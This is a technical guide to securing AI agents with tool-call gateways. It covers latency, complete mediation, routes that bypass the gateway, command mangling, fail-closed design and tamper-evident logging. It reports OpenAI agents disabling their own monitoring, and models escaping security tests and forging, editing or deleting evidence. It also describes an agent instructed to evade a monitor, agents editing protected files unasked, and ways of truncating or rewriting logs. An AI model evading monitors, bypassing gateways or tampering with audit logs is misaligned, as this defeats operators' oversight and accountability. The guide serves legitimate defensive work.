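False blocks can add more delay than the checks themselves. After a false block, the agent needs at least one more model turn to try something else. That turn takes 4.6 seconds, as long as about 2,000 Praetor checks, so retries take more time than checks if the gateway falsely blocks more than one call in 2,000. Runs in *NOMOS* averaged 21.3 seconds with the gateway and 20.1 without. False blocks may explain the difference, which is far too large to come from checks that take microseconds. An operator who wants a faster agent should usually reduce false blocks before speeding up the lookup.

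Milliseconds do matter when the agent makes calls with little or no model time between them. Suppose the agent writes a script that looks up 1,000 customers one after another, with each lookup passing through the gateway. Praetor would add about 2 seconds in total, and Aegis, with 500 tools, would add about 65 seconds. Aegis also limits each agent to 100 requests per minute, so the script would take about ten minutes no matter how fast the checks were.

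Faster hardware would have a similar effect. According to *Exstill* (2026), which presents a processor designed to speed up text generation, a small model on a graphics processor takes about 2 ms per token (a word or part of a word). A 1,000-token turn therefore takes 2 to 3 seconds. Hardware 100 times faster would cut that to 20 to 30 ms. Praetor would then add about a tenth to the model's time, and Aegis with 500 tools would take longer than the model.

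The number of agents is less likely to be a problem. Claude Sonnet 5 took about 3.6 steps per minute in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, so a gateway that handles 12,500 calls per second could serve about 200,000 agents working at that rate if their calls were evenly spread over time.

### Waiting for a person is a delay too

Aegis holds high-risk calls for a human reviewer. The agent stops completely while it waits, so it can't run other tools or call its model. The software checks for a decision every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. Even an instant approval adds about a second of delay on average, because the agent resumes only at the next check. The 8.3 ms median delay that Yuan and colleagues report covers only the automatic steps.

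A few calls sent to a person can account for most of the total delay. If 1% of calls go to a person who takes two minutes to answer, the average delay is 1.2 seconds per call, the same as sending every call to *Agent-Sentry*'s judge. At that rate, about 18% of tasks with 20 calls would pause at least once.

When the five minutes run out, the gateway should halt the call. If it let the call run, an attacker would only have to wait until nobody was on duty. But an agent working overnight would then wait five minutes on every held call, only to have it halted.

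For work that isn't urgent, the gateway could instead refuse the call immediately and return an "approval pending" error. The agent could then set the ticket aside and start the next one in a new session. Once a person approves the call, the agent can issue it again. The approval should cover only that exact call and expire after one use, as approvals do in *NOMOS*, or an attacker could reuse it.

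Operators can also control how many calls wait for a person. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, describe a small guard model that estimates the probabilities that a call should run, go to a person or be refused. If refusal is the most probable outcome, the guard refuses the call. Otherwise, it lets the call run only if

`P(run) / (P(run) + P(ask)) ≥ threshold`

and asks a person if not. Raising the threshold sends more calls to people without any retraining of the model. An operator can replay recorded calls at several thresholds to find one that produces no more questions than the staff can answer promptly, then check how many calls that needed a person's approval would run without it.

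## Place the gateway where every tool call must pass it

Dang requires a gateway to work without changes to the model's weights, the system prompt or the reasoning loop. This makes the gateway easy to add, but it does not prevent tool calls from bypassing it.

Routing every tool call through the gateway applies an older computer security requirement, now known as complete mediation. Under the definition in *PACE* (2026), every security-relevant access must pass through a mechanism that resists tampering and that people can analyze. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) traces the requirement to James P. Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program attempts.

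A gateway can meet Dang's requirement without meeting Anderson's. Changing one line of configuration sends an agent's ordinary calls through Praetor, but the agent's machine may still have other routes to the mail server. Dang's threat model excludes those routes. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes a similar control for fleets of agents, also limits its guarantee to actions that pass through its instrumented software. The operator must therefore close the other routes with network rules, file permissions and control of passwords. These measures don't change the model or its prompt, so a deployment can satisfy both requirements.

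Tampering is also a practical concern. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### Five places to intercept a call

When the ticket agent sends an email, the model's reply contains a `send_email` call. A client library parses the reply, and the agent's framework passes the call to a tool, perhaps over the Model Context Protocol. The tool then opens a connection to the mail service through the operating system. A gateway can intercept the action at any of these steps.

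Aegis, the per-call filter by Yuan and colleagues, patches the client libraries it detects once a developer adds two lines of code. It supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. When a model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library sends the call to a separate Aegis server and pauses the agent until the server answers.

Praetor runs in the background on the agent's machine. The framework sends it calls through a Unix socket, a local connection between programs. Praetor forwards each permitted call and returns the tool's result. A protocol proxy does the same between an agent and its Model Context Protocol servers. Liu and colleagues used a gateway in this position to record the inputs, outputs and order of calls.

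*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the gateway on a separate machine, which agents reach through the Model Context Protocol or ordinary web requests. The agents have no credentials for that machine, so a hijacked agent cannot read or rewrite the gateway's rules.

Other systems work below the level of tool calls. ActPlane, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Tether, by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and evaluates the command by the system calls it makes.

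| Place | What to install | What it can observe | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client library (Aegis) | A package, two lines of code and a server | Tool calls in the model's replies | Calls from unpatched libraries, and actions inside scripts |
| Local socket (Praetor) | A background program and one changed line of configuration | Calls that the framework sends to the socket, and their results | Built-in tools that don't use the socket, and direct connections |
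| Protocol proxy | A proxy, and a configuration that points the agent to it | Calls to tools behind the proxy, and their results | Built-in tools, and servers that the agent contacts directly |
| Another machine (aiAuthZ) | A server, and signing keys for users | Signed user messages, and calls sent to the server | The same as for a proxy, unless the operator closes those routes |
| Operating system (ActPlane, Tether) | Kernel checks, or a sandbox that traces system calls | Programs, files and connections, including those that scripts use | The meaning of text, and what a remote service does with a request |

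Built-in tools are the easiest gap to overlook. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes (the programs that run the agent loop) with an external gateway but left the runtimes' own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used these built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. This can happen even if an attacker doesn't know about the gateway, because a model with two tools for the same job may use the unguarded one.

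Kodathala gives three remedies. A configuration checker reports an error if the runtime has both the gateway and overlapping built-in tools. A locked network lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway, and the machine has no access to the host's files. A credential broker keeps passwords and keys on the gateway, which inserts them into a call only after approving it.

Kodathala considers the broker the strongest of these, but it protects only services that require a password or key. A script on the agent's machine can't log in to the company's mail server, but it can still send customer data to an attacker's website that requires no password. Operators should therefore use the locked network and the broker together.

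They should also check whether the gateway carries out calls itself or only decides whether to allow them. By default, aiAuthZ returns "allow" or "deny" and leaves the call to the runtime, so protection depends on the runtime enforcing that decision. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself. That mode is safer because a runtime that fails to enforce a denial still can't send an email if only the gateway has the mail password.

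A gateway on the agent's own machine needs protection from the agent's tools. If Praetor runs under the same user account as an agent that can write files, the agent might replace the profile or stop the program. The operator should give the gateway its own account and deny the agent write access to the profile. Separate accounts can't protect a patched library, because the patch runs inside the agent's process. A tool that runs Python code in that process might remove the patch, though an injection that controls only the model's text can't.

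### A shell command can do almost anything

A behavioral profile works best when a tool's name indicates what the tool does. `send_email` sends an email, but `run_shell` can list a folder, upload a customer database or delete it. If the profile permits `run_shell` after `read_ticket`, it permits all three actions, and only the guard on the command text can distinguish them.

Even that text may reveal little. The effect of `python report.py` depends on the contents of `report.py`, which the agent may have written one call earlier. Coding agents normally write files and then run them, so the order of calls looks right. The command may also match an entry on a list of exact recorded commands. *VIGIL* acknowledges that its checker can't examine actions inside an opaque script because they never appear as tool calls.

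Zheng and colleagues measured how much such checks miss. They took 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before committing code, and had an agent generate 190 sessions. In 114 of these, the agent broke the rule with a direct tool call, through a script it had written, or through a file started by a harmless-looking command. Three systems that examined tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations overall, but almost none of those hidden behind harmless-looking commands. ActPlane detected 77.2% because its kernel checks also cover every program that the agent's commands start.

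Many of ActPlane's misses came from rules that were too narrow. A language model had translated the rules from the projects' written instructions. After the model revised them using the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same sessions, so new violations would probably be harder to catch. Other rules were too broad, and ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that complied. An operator who writes rules this way needs to test them on legitimate work as carefully as they would test a learned profile.

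Kernel checks also have limits. A rule against running `git` doesn't apply to a custom program that does the same job, although the kernel can still observe that program's file writes and network connections. ActPlane doesn't examine file contents either. An email to a customer and an email to an attacker may both appear to the operating system as connections to the same mail provider, so the ticket agent would still need a gateway that can read the recipient's address.

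Tether determines what a command does by running it where its changes can't reach the real files. It puts a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's system calls, and has a local proxy hold outgoing network requests. It uses these records to infer simple actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks those actions against written rules. If the rules permit every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them.

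Sistla and colleagues give an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether labels the inventory as sensitive, and the label follows the data into the report. Tether therefore permits the first upload and blocks the second.

Tether's proxy decides on each network request as it arrives, based on what the command has done so far. If it later breaks a rule, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't recall requests the proxy has already released.

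In tests on recorded sessions from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks. It wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless sessions on the first benchmark (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 on the second (5.0%). These results cover only sessions whose actions all ran in the foreground and were of kinds Tether can model, which excluded background processes and database queries. Tether can block these outright, but many agents need them for ordinary work.

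Among the other sessions that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgment about content. For example, an agent may put harmful code into a file it has permission to edit, and its system calls look the same as those for a useful edit. The false-positive rates may also be higher outside these benchmarks, since the researchers refined their rules on benchmark sessions.

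In 50 of the 74 false positives, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it contacted a host the task had not declared. A cautious operator might want to stop both. The other 17 involved sensitive files that the agent had opened, for instance by searching every file on the machine for a word. Tether can't detect whether the agent used what it opened, so it treats the contents as used.

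Attack tests also exposed mistakes in the tracing. An agent instructed to evade the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which, among other things, did not track hard links (additional names for the same file). After fixes, the success rate fell to zero on the ten test tasks. Tether decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated services, so a live deployment would need an additional proxy to read the contents of most requests.

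For the ticket agent, the simplest solution is to remove the shell. If the agent uses it only to count open tickets, the operator can provide a `count_tickets` tool instead, which the profile can describe accurately. An agent that needs a shell should run it in a sandbox without stored passwords or unrestricted network access, and with checks at the operating-system level. The tool-call gateway can then mainly check emails, payments and other actions on remote services, which cannot be tested in a disposable copy.

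### The call that runs may differ from the call that passed

After the gateway approves a call, other software often handles it and may change it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often shell commands are changed this way. A command can pass through five stages between the model and the program that runs it, and each stage may interpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks again. On Windows, for example, the command interpreter `cmd.exe` ends a command at its first line break, so the remaining lines never run.

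Their main data were 47,828 shell calls by six developers at one company, recorded on Windows over 11 weeks. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, and none of the simpler calls. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten agent programs the researchers measured changed some calls.

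These were accidents, and the study doesn't show how often an attacker could exploit them. They still weaken the guarantee of soundness, which applies to the call the gateway approved. If a later program drops a quotation mark, a different command runs without being checked against the profile. An attacker who knew about such a change could try to write a command that becomes harmful only after the change.

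Calls with named parameters carry a similar risk. If a call contains the recipient field twice, one program may read the first value and another the last. The gateway could then approve the customer's address while the mail tool uses the attacker's. To prevent this, the gateway should reject duplicate fields, check the values it has read, and build the outgoing call from those values instead of forwarding the original text.

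INTACT, Yang and colleagues' repair for shell commands, passes the command through a channel that the next program doesn't reinterpret, such as a file, and refuses the command if no such channel exists. It recovered 79.2% of the benchmark failures in which a call had changed. A gateway should also refuse a command when it has no such channel, because otherwise it would run something it hasn't checked.

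Placing the gateway directly in front of the tool leaves fewer programs that can change a call after it is checked. Aegis checks the call as it appears in the model's reply, so it misses any changes the framework or shell makes later.

A tester can measure the remaining gap by replacing each tool with a dummy that records what it receives, then comparing the record with what the gateway approved. The comparison should use the receiving program's parser, because differently written commands can mean the same thing. In one test, comparing only the text wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 pairs with the same meaning.

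The gateway also relies on its record of earlier calls, which can be wrong even if every call arrives intact. Praetor moves a session to its next state when it forwards a call, whether or not the tool succeeds. If `write_summary` fails, the session still moves to the state from which `send_email` is normal. This may be harmless for a summary, but a rule that requires a confirmation before a payment should count only confirmations that the tool reports as successful. ActPlane's rules can check for success, for example by requiring that a test command finished without an error.

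Outsiders may also be able to write to the history, as when a single planted line defeated the provenance check. Kekatos and colleagues also found a bug in their own software. It recognized approvals by searching for words and fragments such as "ack", which also occurred in the names of unrelated Slack tools. It had also mistaken some read-only calls for approvals. A gateway should accept an approval only from the system where a person gave it, and never infer one from the wording of a call.

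Builders can't fully test rules about history on existing benchmarks. Kekatos and colleagues report that the recorded sessions they used rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. They propose a trace format with twelve fields to make such rules testable. An operator who records a benign corpus should include approvals, times and tool results from the start, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

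### What tool calls don't reveal

A gateway that receives only tool calls has no access to the user's request. It also has no direct record of where a parameter value came from, although the value's origin can distinguish an attack from a legitimate call that looks the same. Liu and colleagues designed their system around this limit because confidentiality often prevents operators from obtaining an agent's prompts or reasoning.

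*Agent-Sentry* fills part of this gap by adding instructions to the system prompt, which Dang's requirement rules out. Only the program's code is unmodified, although the paper describes the agent itself that way. An operator who buys a closed agent may not be able to change the prompt.

An ordinary tool call also doesn't identify the person giving instructions. With aiAuthZ, the user's software signs every message with a secret key, and each tool call must include the identifier of the latest signed message. An outsider who writes "the owner has approved this" in a ticket doesn't change whose permissions apply.

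Kodathala tested this on nine scenarios reconstructed from documented agent failures. The full system blocked the attack in all nine, while a version without user identities blocked four. In the other five, an outsider asked for something that the owner was allowed to do, so a rule based on the action alone could not block the outsider without also blocking the owner. The sample is small, but the reasoning applies generally to agents that serve several people with different permissions.

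Signed messages require more integration work, since the user's software must create the signatures and the runtime must pass on the identifiers. They also don't stop an injection that acts with the current user's own permissions. If an employee who is allowed to email anyone asks the agent to process a ticket with malicious instructions to send an email, the signature is valid, and only the rules about recipients and other parameters can stop the email.

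Some attacks involve no tool call. *Agent-Sentry* describes injections that make the agent summarize an email incorrectly or include a phishing link in its answer. A tool-call gateway never receives that answer. The gateway can check the ticket agent's replies to customers because they go through `send_email`, but an answer shown directly to an employee needs a separate filter.

### Tell the agent enough to recover

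When the gateway halts a call, it should return an error that the agent can't confuse with a result. Otherwise, the agent might tell a customer that it sent an email that the gateway had stopped. Praetor returns a sanitized error, while aiAuthZ uses the protocol's own error messages and includes a reason, such as the file path that a rule forbids.

Explaining a violation to an agent can make it much more likely to comply. Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of message in ActPlane, keeping the kernel checks the same. The agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations when the message explained which rule it had broken and how to comply, but after only 31.4% when the message was a generic refusal.

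No attacker was directing the agents in that experiment. If an agent were hijacked, the message "write a summary before sending email" could help the attacker get an email through. It would help only a little, since Dang's attacker could already discover most of the permitted order by trial. Exact limits are more useful to an attacker. If a refusal reported how far a text was from the permitted range, the attacker could reword the text step by step to reduce that distance.

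A sensible refusal gives the general rule and a safe alternative, such as handing the ticket to a person. Distances, limits and lists of permitted values belong in the operator's log. The message shouldn't quote the rejected parameters, because that would put the attacker's text into the model's input again. For more serious violations, ActPlane can also terminate the program so it can't try another route. It does this only after the forbidden operation has happened, so irreversible actions need its other option, which blocks the operation in advance.

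### Decide what happens when the gateway fails

A gateway can crash, lose its network connection or take too long to answer. If it then lets calls pass unchecked, it fails open, and anyone who can cause a failure can get around it. A gateway that is supposed to be sound must therefore fail closed by stopping all calls, even though the agent can't work until someone repairs the gateway.

This placement reduces availability. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, when the agents behind it can't use any tools. A standby gateway can reduce the interruption, but it needs the current state of every session to determine which calls should come next.

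The gateway's position partly determines how it fails. If it forwards the calls and holds the passwords, a crash stops all calls automatically. If it only approves or refuses calls, the agent's runtime must treat a missing answer as a refusal. With a patched library, an update may rename the function that the patch replaces. Calls could then run unchecked without any error message, so the operator should test the patch after every update.

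The designer needs to make the same decision about timeouts. When tracing timed out during their evaluation, Sistla and colleagues counted the session as allowed. This didn't inflate the detection rate, since only one attack session timed out and Tether had already blocked it. But in live use, an attacker could deliberately make a command slow, so the gateway should halt any command whose tracing times out.

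A restart can also erase the record of earlier calls, because Praetor holds each session's state in memory. If the restarted gateway returned every session to the start state, an attacker would be able to erase that record by crashing the gateway. The gateway should either save each state to disk before it forwards the next call, or end all open sessions after a restart.

An operator can test all of this in a staging environment by stopping the gateway mid-session. Every tool call should then fail. If one succeeds, either the software fails open or the agent has a route around the gateway. The operator should repeat the test with the gateway frozen, so that it accepts connections but never answers, because programs often handle an unresponsive server differently from one that is down.

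## Keep a log in which deletions and changes can be detected

Dang requires only that tampering with the log of halted calls be detectable. To prevent tampering, the operator would need storage that blocks overwrites and that the machine's own administrators cannot reconfigure.

Intruders may tamper with a log, but so may an employee who wants to hide a mistake, a company in a dispute that wants to change the record of events, or an AI agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from internal security tests and gained access to other companies' systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

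### A chain of three entries

Praetor's log uses SHA-256, a function that turns any amount of data into a 32-byte digest. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it:

`digest(n) = SHA-256(digest(n−1), data(n))`

Here is a chain for three halted calls, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

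| Entry | Event | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, halted `send_email` to an outsider | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:31, halted `send_email` to the same outsider | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 10:02, halted a $900 refund | b204 | 59af |

Suppose an employee edits entry 2 to replace the outsider's address with a customer's. A verification program recomputes the entry's digest and gets e83d, but entry 3 still contains the original digest, b204, so the program reports a break. Deleting entry 2 also causes a break, because entry 3 then follows entry 1, whose digest is 7c1e.

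**If someone cuts entry 3 off the end of the log**, the verification program finds no error, because the first two entries still form a valid chain and neither refers to a third.

**Someone recomputes the chain.** A person who controls the machine can edit entry 2, write its new digest into entry 3, and recompute the digest of entry 3, so that every link matches again. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so anyone can compute the digests, and doing so is fast even for a long log.

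In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a log of 10,000 events by editing or deleting an event at each of ten positions. A chain alone revealed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event. It also never revealed a fork, in which someone writes a second history that branches from the real one.

Builders also need to avoid false alarms. If a database returns the amount 84 as 84.0, or returns the fields in a different order, the digest changes even though nobody has tampered with the entry. The gateway should convert each entry to bytes by fixed rules before computing its digest. It should also send all entries through a single writer, as Bindschaedler's recorder does. Otherwise, if two sessions halt calls at the same moment, both might link their entries to entry 3.

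### Signatures, outside copies and witnesses

A digital signature prevents forgery by anyone who lacks the secret signing key. Aegis, the per-call filter by Yuan and colleagues, signs its records with a separate key for each agent. If an employee can edit the log file but can't read the key, they can recompute the digests and not the signatures.

This protection fails if the intruder controls the machine that holds the key. A separate signing machine helps, although an intruder might still get it to sign false entries. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published another remedy in 1999, which is to replace the key after every entry with a value computed from it and erase the old key. An intruder who steals the current key then can't forge earlier entries. But signatures don't reveal a missing final entry, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid.

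To detect truncation, the operator needs to publish the latest digest somewhere the intruder can't change it. If an auditor received 59af at 10:05, a log that ends at b204 is incomplete, and a recomputed chain will end in a different digest. That place can be write-once storage under another account, a timestamping service, or a transparency log (a public log that only accepts additions). Kodathala provides a function that returns the latest digest for this purpose and acknowledges that without an outside copy, nobody could detect a complete rewrite.

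The operator of the outside log might also show one history to an auditor and a different one to a regulator. Independent witnesses make this harder. Each witness keeps the last digest it signed and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old one. Suppose the auditor and the regulator each accept a digest only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the operator can't get both histories accepted unless a witness breaks the signing rule.

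Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two companies can agree on an auditor in advance, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper than a public blockchain. A public blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

### The publication interval is the window for deletion

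An outside digest protects only the entries that existed when the gateway published it. Suppose the gateway publishes a digest every hour on the hour, and an intruder takes over the machine at 10:50. The intruder can delete the 10:02 entry and everything after it without detection, then let the gateway publish a digest of the shortened log at 11:00. Any change to the 09:14 and 09:31 entries would still be detectable, because the 10:00 digest covers them.

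A shorter interval costs more if each publication has a fee. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing digests for 100,000 events on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Events per publication | Longest exposure at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
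| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

They measured the computation that each publication needed on a test network, but assumed the fees and exchange rate, so actual prices will differ.

For a log of halted calls, the gateway should publish at fixed time intervals, not after a set number of entries. If it halts 20 calls a day, a batch of 100 takes five days to fill, and an intruder could delete any of those entries in the meantime. Publishing every minute would cost about $99 for a 30-day month at the fee assumed for the cheaper network. The gateway should publish even when it has no new entries, so that an outside monitor can raise an alarm when a publication is late. Otherwise, an intruder could gain more time to delete entries by stopping publication.

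Publishing a digest doesn't preserve the entry. If the intruder erases the whole log, the auditor can prove that a log existed but can't recover its contents. The gateway should therefore also copy each entry to a second machine. If it waits for that machine to confirm the copy before it answers the agent, an intruder must compromise both machines to delete the entry. Waiting adds a network round trip to each call.

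### Merkle trees make short proofs

With a hash chain, proving that an old entry belongs to the published log means handing over every later entry. If the log has a million entries of 512 bytes each, the proof for the first entry takes about 512 MB, much of it about other customers.

A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. For four entries with digests A, B, C and D, the program first computes a digest of each pair, then a digest of the two results:

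`AB = SHA-256(A, B)`

`CD = SHA-256(C, D)`

`root = SHA-256(AB, CD)`

The operator publishes only the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator hands over that entry with the digests D and AB. The recipient computes C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD, then compares the result with the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a million entries needs about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log for agents on personal computers and reports a measured proof size of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, which equals the expected 14 digests.

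A similar short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log begins with exactly the entries in yesterday's. Witnesses can check it before they sign, without reading the entries.

A log that uses a tree still needs outside publication. When Bindschaedler and colleagues added a tree to their chain, the detection rate for edits and deletions rose from 90% to 100% because the verification program compared events with stored digests that the simulated attacker had left unchanged. A real intruder who controlled the machine could recompute those digests too. The system detected no forks until the researchers added outside publication.

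### Praetor records only the calls it halts

Praetor writes each halted call to disk before it returns the error to the agent, so a crash can't leave the agent with a refusal that is missing from the log. The design also includes regular publication to a transparency log, but Dang left this out of the open-source version for simplicity. An intruder can therefore truncate or recompute that version's chain without being detected, unless whoever installs it adds the publication step.

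More seriously, the log omits every call the gateway allows. It would therefore have no entry for the malicious call in any of the 330 attacks that succeeded in Dang's main test, and an investigator would have a reliable record only of the attacks that failed. The log also couldn't show that an agent had paid the same customer a permitted refund 50 times.

Even the entry for a halted call can lack information the operator needs. It contains the session identifier, the current state, the tool, its parameters and the time. The state includes the names of earlier tools but not their parameters. If the agent called `read_ticket` and then tried to email an outsider, the entry shows that it read a ticket but not which one. The operator would need another log to find the malicious ticket and remove it before other agents read it.

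Aegis records every decision, including those by human reviewers. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, does the same and also records each attempt to verify a user's identity. An operator who chooses Praetor should add entries for allowed calls, ideally two per call. The gateway would write the first before it forwards the call and the second when the tool responds. If the machine crashes in between, staff can find the first entry without a second and check whether the call took effect, for example whether an email was sent.

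Logging every call, rather than only halted ones, takes little storage. At 512 bytes per entry, a million entries take up about half a gigabyte. Speed needs more attention, because the gateway has to wait for the disk on every call. Zhang's system, which commits every action to its log, handled about 400 actions per second, compared with Praetor's 12,500 calls per second. Even 400 per second is enough for about 6,700 agents making 3.6 calls per minute each, the rate measured for Claude Sonnet 5.

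A gateway cannot record calls that bypass it, and a compromised gateway can record a harmless call in place of the real one. As Brömme points out, a digest proves that a record has not changed, but not that it was true when it was written. Operators should therefore compare the log regularly with records from the tools themselves. If the mail server sent 412 messages for the agent and the log contains only 409, operators should find out why three are missing.

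### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

A complete log contains customers' names, email addresses and messages. The operator may have to delete these when a customer asks or a retention period ends, but removing an entry from a hash chain looks exactly like tampering.

aiAuthZ separates the content from the chain. It encrypts the content of each entry and computes the chain from a digest of that content, along with the decision and other details. To delete personal data, it clears the encrypted content and leaves the rest of the entry in place. It also adds a new entry to record the deletion. The verification program can still check every link, and an auditor can still find out that the gateway allowed an email at 09:31, but not what the email said.

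Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, which the software computes from a key for the whole batch. Destroying only the event's key does not make the event permanently unreadable, because the software can compute the key again. The operator must also destroy the batch key, which makes every other event in the batch unreadable unless the operator first saves their keys. A builder who expects many deletion requests should use an independent random key for each event.

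The digest that remains can also reveal personal data. If the content was only a ten-digit phone number, someone could quickly compute the digests of all ten billion possibilities and find the match. The gateway should add a long random value to the content before computing the digest, then destroy that value with the content. Names and addresses must also stay out of the permanent part of the entry. Backup copies need the same treatment. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that whether these measures satisfy the EU's data protection law depends on the case.

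Passwords and access keys shouldn't enter the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a recorder that scans agent records for secrets and signs a statement of what it removed. After repairs, its rules removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless look-alikes intact. A secret in a format the scanner doesn't recognize would remain in the record, and the signed statement wouldn't mention it.

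### What two recent designs cost

Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, stores a structured record of each action, with the proposed call, any human approval and the result. It combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and publication on a blockchain. In tests with 10,000 synthetic events, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds, or about 1% of Praetor's 2.2 ms delay.

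The slowest 1% of events took about 30 ms or more, because every hundredth event completed a batch and the software then had to build a tree and sign a transaction. A gateway should do that work in the background so that no tool call waits for it. The test did not include the time to send the transaction over the network.

NovaFabric packages the record of a whole run with a signature and a trusted timestamp, then enters it in a Merkle log. Independent witnesses also sign the log's digests. Over 100 runs, the records averaged 76 KB. Runs with recording took 3.2% longer on average, but the 95% confidence interval was −10.5% to 16.9%, so the slowdown could be ordinary variation. The verification program rejected all three kinds of tampering tested: a changed field, a missing signature package and an altered timestamp.

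The Flight Recorder's design is the better starting point for a gateway because it protects each call separately. A signature on a whole run comes too late if an intruder takes over halfway through. NovaFabric's larger records are more useful for reconstructing why an agent acted as it did, since they also cover model calls and the software environment.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili also reports failures that a hash chain would not detect. An early version recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals, and gave no error. In another test, a server accepted 41,774 uploads and reported success, but wrote nothing to its index database because the tables didn't exist.

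### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Zhang notes that Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, credit checks, and life and health insurance. An agent that only answers support tickets would not normally be high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably would.

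These duties do not apply yet. Zhang gives a start date of August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) give the same new dates. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though The Legal 500 notes that systems intended for public authorities are treated separately.

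The Act does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. But a log of only halted calls would meet the recording duty poorly, because it would omit everything the agent did.

### Acceptance tests

Testers should work on a copy of the log and run the verification program on a separate machine, with its own copy of the published digests. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the gateway's machine could replace the program with one that always reports success.

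1. **Edit.** Change one character in a middle entry, then in the last published entry. The program should report both changes. aiAuthZ's program also distinguishes a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous digest and a wrong digest for the entry itself, which helps staff find the cause.

2. **Delete.** Remove a middle entry and renumber the rest. The program should report a break at that point. Then delete the content of another entry through the approved procedure for personal data, which should cause no error.

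3. **Truncate.** Cut off several entries that the last published digest covers. The program must report that the log is too short. Next, cut off only newer entries, which the program can't detect without another copy. The age of the oldest entry that testers can remove this way is the real window, and it may be longer than the configured interval if publication runs late.

4. **Rewrite.** Edit an early entry and recompute every later digest, using any signing keys stored on the gateway's machine. Only the comparison with the outside digest may reveal this, so a product that passes the first two tests can still fail here.

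5. **Crash during a write.** Cut the power to a test machine at random moments while the agent is making calls. Killing only the gateway program is too easy a test, because the operating system may still finish writing the data to disk. After the restart, every refusal that the agent received must be in the log. If the gateway also logs allowed calls, so must every call that reached a tool. The gateway should detect a half-written entry, report it, and continue the chain from the last complete one. If it started a new chain, an intruder could use a crash to discard the old one.

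6. **Count.** Send 1,000 known calls through the gateway, including some that it should halt, and compare them with the entries in the log. Repeat the test with the log's disk full and its database unavailable. In both cases, the gateway should halt all calls until it can write again.

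## Update the profile as the agent and its tools change

A profile describes how the agent behaved during recording. When the agent's legitimate work changes (concept drift), the gateway halts the new calls along with any attacks, and the operator usually learns of the change from failed tasks.

### What makes a profile stale

| Change | What goes wrong | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
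| A new, renamed or replaced tool | The profile has no transition to the tool or from it | Record sessions with the new tool before releasing it |
| A revised system prompt | The agent makes familiar calls in a new order | Rerun the prepared sessions and compare the traces |
| A new language model | Both the order of calls and the wording of texts may shift | The same, with extra attention to the text guards |
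| New users or customers | Values fall outside the recorded ranges, lists and radii | Review the halted values and add sessions for the new group |
| A new embedding model | Every stored centroid and radius becomes meaningless | Recompute all text guards from the stored corpus |

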